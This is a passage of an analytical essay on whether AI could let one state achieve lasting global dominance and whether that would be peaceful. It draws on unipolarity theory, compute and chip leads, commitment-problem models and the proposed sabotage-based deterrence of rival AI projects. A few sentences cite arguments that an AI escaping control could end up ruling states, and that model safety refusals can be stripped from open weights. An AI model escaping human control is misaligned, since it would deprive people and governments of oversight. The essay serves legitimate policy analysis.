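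A 10-point gap is a demanding assumption. Unless the rival's economy shrank, the leading economy would have to grow faster than the 7 to 9 percent a year that Waltz expected of China when it was still poor. AI would have to speed up building factories and power plants as well as office work. The rival would also have to go without similar AI for most of the decade, even though American companies earn money by selling theirs abroad.

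### Weapons that defeat deterrence

Nuclear weapons let a much weaker state preserve its independence, so they are the main obstacle to turning a large lead into a decisive one. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes several ways AI might remove that obstacle. Sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal missile submarines. AI might locate every hardened mobile launcher on land, or make possible a missile defense that stops whatever survives a first strike. The paper also describes possible routes to subnuclear dominance, including next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

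A strategic monopoly would require near-perfect performance. If a rival had 200 warheads and the leader could stop 98 percent of them, four would still get through. The leader could not fully test such a system without starting a war, and the rival could respond with decoys, more warheads or better hiding places. Hendrycks and his co-authors present these weapons as possibilities and do not claim that any particular one will work. They argue more broadly that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so a state that had it alone would not need to know in advance which weapon would succeed. This argument makes a strategic monopoly more plausible, but it assumes that the state keeps its monopoly on superintelligence long enough to build and deploy the weapons it develops.

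These weapons would also make distance matter less. Wohlforth thought that China, Russia and their neighbors would worry more about one another than about a power across an ocean. But a cyberweapon works about as well from another continent as from next door, and so does a system for finding missile launchers. If the United States had such weapons, the Eurasian powers would have more reason to fear it and to set aside their quarrels with one another. AI could therefore increase the leader's power while removing one of the reasons other states had for not opposing it.

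### Control of chips and computing

The United States already has a large lead in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Segal puts the American share of the performance of AI chip clusters in May 2025 at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

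In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Dan Wang says the gap between the two countries is still widening. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and Beijing presses those companies to buy domestic ones. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American designs. He used to think China was better placed in the long run, but has changed his mind over the past year.

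But this lead is much narrower than the one Wohlforth described. According to Wang, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, and the United States has none. Wohlforth cared about breadth because a rival can invest in whatever kind of power the leader lacks. China can do so with electricity, manufacturing and robotics. If it solved its chip problem, it would have most of the other things it needs.

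The United States doesn't control the supply of chips alone, either. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt still consider irreplaceable, makes the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines for producing them. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) therefore write in *The Compute Coalition* about a narrow window for democracies, not just the United States, to pull ahead. Geography puts Washington at a disadvantage, since Taiwan's factories are next to China and an ocean away from the United States.

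Private companies also own most of the assets behind the American lead. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He sees the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons as a sign that the two sides have not settled who governs the technology. Wohlforth could assume that Washington controlled American military power, but it has less control over American AI.

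### How quickly rivals catch up

A lead will not last if rivals can copy it within months. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run them, so anyone with enough chips can use the models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored such models on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

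The lag on the day of release has not grown steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If self-improving AI were already giving the leaders an advantage that others could not close, one likely sign would be a longer lag at each release.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where a lead has more direct military value. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If capability doubled every three months, that lag would amount to a four- to fivefold gap in capability. Even so, in a controlled test that Bogaart and her co-authors describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A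 state with the second-best AI could still do a lot of damage, which makes subnuclear dominance harder to achieve.

These comparisons probably understate the leaders' advantage. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. He adds that Chinese engineers have kept up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation would become harder if American companies kept their best systems for internal research. A country with a good model but a seventh of its rival's computing power can also run far fewer copies of that model.

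Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat the difficulty of catching up as an open question in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They think Washington can affect that difficulty by tightening or loosening export controls. They also expect Beijing's view of the difficulty to influence whether it races or holds back.

### Energy, manufacturing and money

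Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt call the United States and China "AI empires" because other countries depend on their models, chips and cloud services. This control is looser than a hegemon's, and two states have it rather than one. According to Huxiu's summary of the essay, the United States has the best chips and models but lacks minerals and has an aging electricity grid, while China has ample electricity and strong manufacturing but lacks advanced chips.

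They think the outcome may depend less on who builds AGI first than on who can pay for the race. They describe a trilemma in which a great power can have only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare programs. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a new government was introducing old-age pensions. The United States paid about $881 billion in interest in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defense (a narrower measure than the Stockholm institute's). Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) highlights their claim that empires exhaust themselves more often than they fall to an outside enemy. Their claim resembles Waltz's argument about overreach, but they expect the cycle to run much faster.

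The financial part of the argument is open to dispute. Andrew Watt, in a reply on Substack, objects that debt is not a crushing burden for a state that issues the currency it borrows in, and that one should distinguish financial claims from real resources. Private investors also pay for much of American AI, so it does not compete with pensions for tax revenue the way battleships did. The physical limits are harder to overcome, because a government can borrow dollars more easily than it can replace a grid or a chip industry, and each superpower is short of something the other has.

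### What experts expect

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of more than 350 foreign policy leaders from around the world with knowledge of AI, security, law and related fields. The Council asked them to predict, on scales from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent AI governance would be.

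The respondents agreed about governance, with more than 80 percent scoring its coherence below 50. They were split on concentration. Forty-six percent expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, and 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. These answers clustered toward the ends of the scale, and only 10 percent fell between 40 and 60. CFR suggests that the respondents may have disagreed about whether larger models will keep improving at the same rate, or about what counts as diffusion.

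The survey also asked what would change these forecasts. More than 60 percent of respondents thought a government takeover of a leading laboratory, or a serious AI accident, would concentrate capabilities. Over 65 percent thought a major open-source release, or a coalition of developing countries sharing computing power, would spread them. Fifty-three percent expected a conflict between the United States and China to increase concentration.

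The survey measures expectations about who can build frontier AI, which is only one part of national power. Even the concentrated outcome includes two or three actors, so respondents who chose it were not predicting that one state would dominate. But CFR counted actors rather than countries, and the two or three could all be in one country, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are.

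## Whether dominance, or the race for it, would be peaceful

Great powers have often fought over which of them would lead. Wohlforth thought unipolarity removed this cause of war because no state could hope to beat the United States in such a contest. In a passage that Monteiro quotes, he also expected Washington to maintain security institutions that would calm local disputes and keep the other major powers from arming against one another. He thought weaker states would side with the United States because balancing against it would be too great a burden, and that everyone would know which side would win a dispute once the United States joined it.

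Wohlforth wrote that this claim applied with less force to rivalries between regional powers, and to disputes between a major power and a weaker state without close ties to Washington. His theory therefore predicts peace among the strongest states, but it predicts much less about conflicts that involve other states.

### Resistance without a sponsor

Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight one another in a unipolar world, which has only one, so he looks at wars that involve weaker states. He divides these states into major powers, which have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat by any attacker, and minor powers, which do not. Every nuclear-armed state other than the United States counts as a major power, including North Korea.

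Most minor powers accommodate the unipole, but some resist. A state is more likely to resist if the unipole is allied with its regional enemies, or if the state already finds its situation intolerable, as Japan did when it attacked a stronger United States in 1941. With no other great power to sponsor it, such a state has to protect itself, and nuclear weapons offer the best protection. The unipole has reason to act before the state acquires them, because afterward it can hardly coerce the state or overthrow its government. The result may be a preventive war, fought to keep the state from growing stronger.

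Monteiro's evidence includes a remark by Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, after the 1991 Gulf War: "We don't have a patron anymore." In 1999 Serbia hoped that Russia would get NATO to stop bombing it, but Russia eventually pressed Serbia to accept NATO's terms. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons. Monteiro also thought the United States would use force against Iran's nuclear program if necessary, and it did so in 2025.

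Monteiro argues that peace among the major powers depends on the leader's strategy as well as its strength. Wohlforth assumed that the United States would stay engaged and defend the status quo. It could instead try to change the status quo in its favor, as it did in Iraq in 2003, which gives minor powers more reason to arm. Or it could withdraw, and then it would fight fewer wars but the major powers would be freer to fight one another. Even an engaged leader can be distracted. Pakistani forces entered the Kargil sector of Indian-controlled Kashmir while the United States was fighting over Kosovo. The timing may be a coincidence, since Pakistan had drawn up plans for such an operation years earlier.

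### Counting wars

Monteiro also compared how often great powers were at war under each kind of system, counting in great-power years (one great power in one year).

| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars begun per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

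The 59 percent figure is for the United States alone, which was at war in 13 of 22 years, while the earlier percentages are averages over several countries. If one of six great powers is always fighting, there is a great-power war every year, but the average is only 17 percent. Under bipolarity, the 14 years at war could have fallen in at most 14 of 44 calendar years, or 32 percent. Averaging therefore exaggerates the contrast between bipolarity and unipolarity but does not explain all of it.

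A better comparison is between the United States before and after it became a unipole. Monteiro counts 46 years of war for the country between 1776 and 2011, 13 of them from 1990 onward. The other 33 make up about 15 percent of the 214 years before 1990. The United States therefore fought much more often once it had no equal. But 11 of the 13 years came from 2001 onward, in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the measure counts a year of counterinsurgency the same as a year of world war.

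In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) conceded two shortcomings in his earlier work. American power alone did not fully explain why major powers fought so little, because Washington's choice to provide security in the most important regions also mattered. His theory also did not explicitly explain how peace among major powers was connected to conflicts involving minor ones.

He did not concede that the period was violent. He listed other ways to measure war:

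- the number of wars
- the number of people killed
- the chance that any given state is at war in a given year
- the size or cost of armed forces relative to population or output
- the chance that a person will die from organized violence

Wohlforth wrote that by all of these measures the world was more peaceful than at any time since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. He also doubted that Monteiro's theory explained the wars that dominated the count. The theory is about states' incentives, but more than 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

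Monteiro counted how often the leader fights, while Wohlforth measured how much war there is, which is closer to what peacefulness means. However, a low level of war under unipolarity does not show that unipolarity caused it. Wohlforth noted that researchers disagree about the causes, and nuclear deterrence is an obvious alternative. His review also came a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine was outside the American alliance system, so the invasion was close to the kind of war he had excluded in 1999. The invasion therefore does not refute his theory, but the exclusion covers one of the largest wars since 1945.

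### The commitment problem

Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity is peaceful describes a settled distribution of power. The United States reached its position through the Soviet Union's collapse, but a state seeking dominance through AI would have to build its lead while nuclear-armed rivals watched. Monteiro's theory does not cover that buildup either, because he leaves aside how a unipole might gain enough power to become a hegemon.

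Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why such a period can be dangerous even if both sides know each other's strength and would prefer a deal. A rising state can promise to treat its rival well later, but once it is much stronger it will want to break the promise. The rival foresees this and may fight while it still can.

Suppose a rising state and its rival divide something worth 1 in every period, and each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. If the rival fights now, it secures 0.4 per period after subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most 1 this period, and it will get only 0.1 in each later period.

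- Fighting is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0.
- Waiting is worth 1 + (0.9 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 1.9.

The rival fights, even though the rising state has offered it everything available today. A reliable promise of one-third in each later period would raise the rival's value of waiting to 4.0 and remove its reason for war, but the rising state cannot bind itself to keep such a promise.

If war is more destructive, so that fighting yields only 0.15 per period, fighting is worth 1.5 and the rival waits. This destructiveness is the main reason to expect restraint between nuclear powers. But if the rival expects to get nothing after this period, perhaps because it fears losing its independence, waiting is worth only 1.0 and the rival again prefers to fight. The danger therefore depends on how bad the rival expects defeat in the AI race to be, as well as on how destructive war would be.

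Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war are "exceedingly rare." China's rise, for example, took decades. If AI-driven growth matched the fastest forecasts, it would produce a shift that large and rapid.

Powell finds the same mechanism in conflicts over things that bring future power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Taiwan's chip factories could be another such source of conflict in an AI race. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argues that rising powers with nuclear weapons have less reason to mount a military challenge if the leader lets their economies grow. If AI becomes a major source of growth, American export controls that deny China the best chips would give it more reason to challenge the United States.

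### Whether a rival would attack

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify a war. Opponents in war make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have left the attacking army encircled. An AI could pick the best gamble, but it could still fail. Weisiger also points to Ukraine, where each improvement in drones has led to new defenses, including jamming and simple netting. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the core interests of states that have them.

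James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He cites the familiar problems of decoys and testing, and adds that a defender could disconnect important systems from outside networks.

In terms of the example, Weisiger and Fearon argue that a nuclear-armed rival would keep far more than 0.1 after losing the race. If they are right and the rival agrees, it has little reason to attack. But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that decisions depend on what leaders believe. A government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Weisiger himself expects preventive conflict to be unlikely only if policymakers share his view of AGI's limits.

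Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons both for and against expecting an AI race to lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the other side's program. It is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

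Experts disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which no one knows what rivals can do, so fast and open development could help. Miles Brundage replies that haste is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. The commitment problem partly supports both views. A quick transition leaves a rival less time to organize an attack, but it also shifts more power in each period, which makes it harder for the leader to compensate the rival for the loss.

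The third part of the "triple risk," after losing the race and starting a war, is losing control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI that escaped control could end up ruling states. This possibility makes war harder to prevent, because a rival that trusts the leader's intentions may still fear an accident. They suggest that countries share research on keeping AI under control, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They also find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

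### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before a state achieves dominance. They cite as precedents the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. They oppose a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because satellites could easily find its facilities and China would not wait for it to succeed.

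They propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Building a data center underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

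If MAIM worked, it would keep the peace by stopping anyone from winning, which is the reverse of Wohlforth's mechanism. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that MAIM is already the default because sabotage is easier than protection. Sabotage may be easier in a single attack, but preventing dominance requires a long delay. In the earlier example, suppose a rival that attacks gets 0.4 per period until the leader recovers and wins, and 0.1 per period after that. An attack that delays the leader's victory by three periods is worth 1.8 to the rival, slightly less than waiting, while one that delays it by four is worth 2.0, slightly more. A rival that can cause only short delays must keep attacking, and each attack risks escalation.

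Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames its own software, but deterrence requires the victim to know that rivals can and will interfere. Mueller adds that a state cannot easily deter attacks it cannot trace. Governments would also have to tell a bid for dominance from the training of an ordinary commercial model, which may use the same chips.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recognize much of this. They want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. They compare these measures to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defenses to preserve mutual vulnerability. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, so MAIM is better understood as a way to gain time for an agreement than as a lasting source of peace.

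### What would restrain the winner

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that they would be safe if it won. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this and identify two obstacles. First, a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Second, a government that sincerely intends to show restraint may change its mind, or lose office, before it gains the power to dominate.

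Some familiar signals, such as spending a fortune to prove good intentions, would not work for the United States because an aggressive American government would be willing to spend just as much. Avoiding a preventive war would leave it free to dominate everyone later, and the money would already be gone when it decided whether to keep its word. A useful penalty has to apply only if the leader breaks its promise, and it has to exceed the gain from doing so. In the earlier example, a leader that cut its rival's share from one-third to 0.1 would gain about 0.23 in every later period, worth 2.3 in total. The penalty would therefore have to be worth more than everything the states have to divide over two periods.

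Damage to its reputation is unlikely to hurt a winner much. Governments usually keep promises to one another partly because they will need cooperation later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

They therefore consider penalties that do not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host would agree to seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another state. A winner might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. Weapons that fire only in response to aggression would be another safeguard, if rivals could verify this limit and the country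 had no large arsenal without it. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty, but they cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's weights can easily remove them.

American law offers some restraint, but it has gaps. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required consultation with Congress before a "significant armed conflict," defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An automated first strike might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon. Presidents can also delay telling most of Congress about covert action.

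These proposals look weak if a rival is certain that the United States will gain the power to dominate and will use it. Real governments would be less sure. If the American project failed, the rival would keep half in each later period, and waiting would be worth 5.5. Since war is worth 4.0, the rival would attack only if it thought the chance of American dominance was above about 42 percent. Modest reassurance could be enough to keep a government near that threshold from attacking. The promise might also need to last only until other countries caught up.

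A winner might still find conquest unrewarding. Weisiger notes that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and he expects nationalist resistance to grow if people suspect AI propaganda. But such resistance would restrain a state that wants to govern foreigners more than one that only wants to disarm or threaten them. AI could also make governing easier. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime." Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, in which case Congress and the voters would not restrain the United States either.

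Monteiro thought a unipole without self-restraint would eventually meet external limits, because other states would acquire nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would remove those limits. Wars between states might then become very rare. The world could also do well on every measure in Wohlforth's 2012 list, because those measures are of fighting and armies, and a state that no one can resist may need little of either to get its way.
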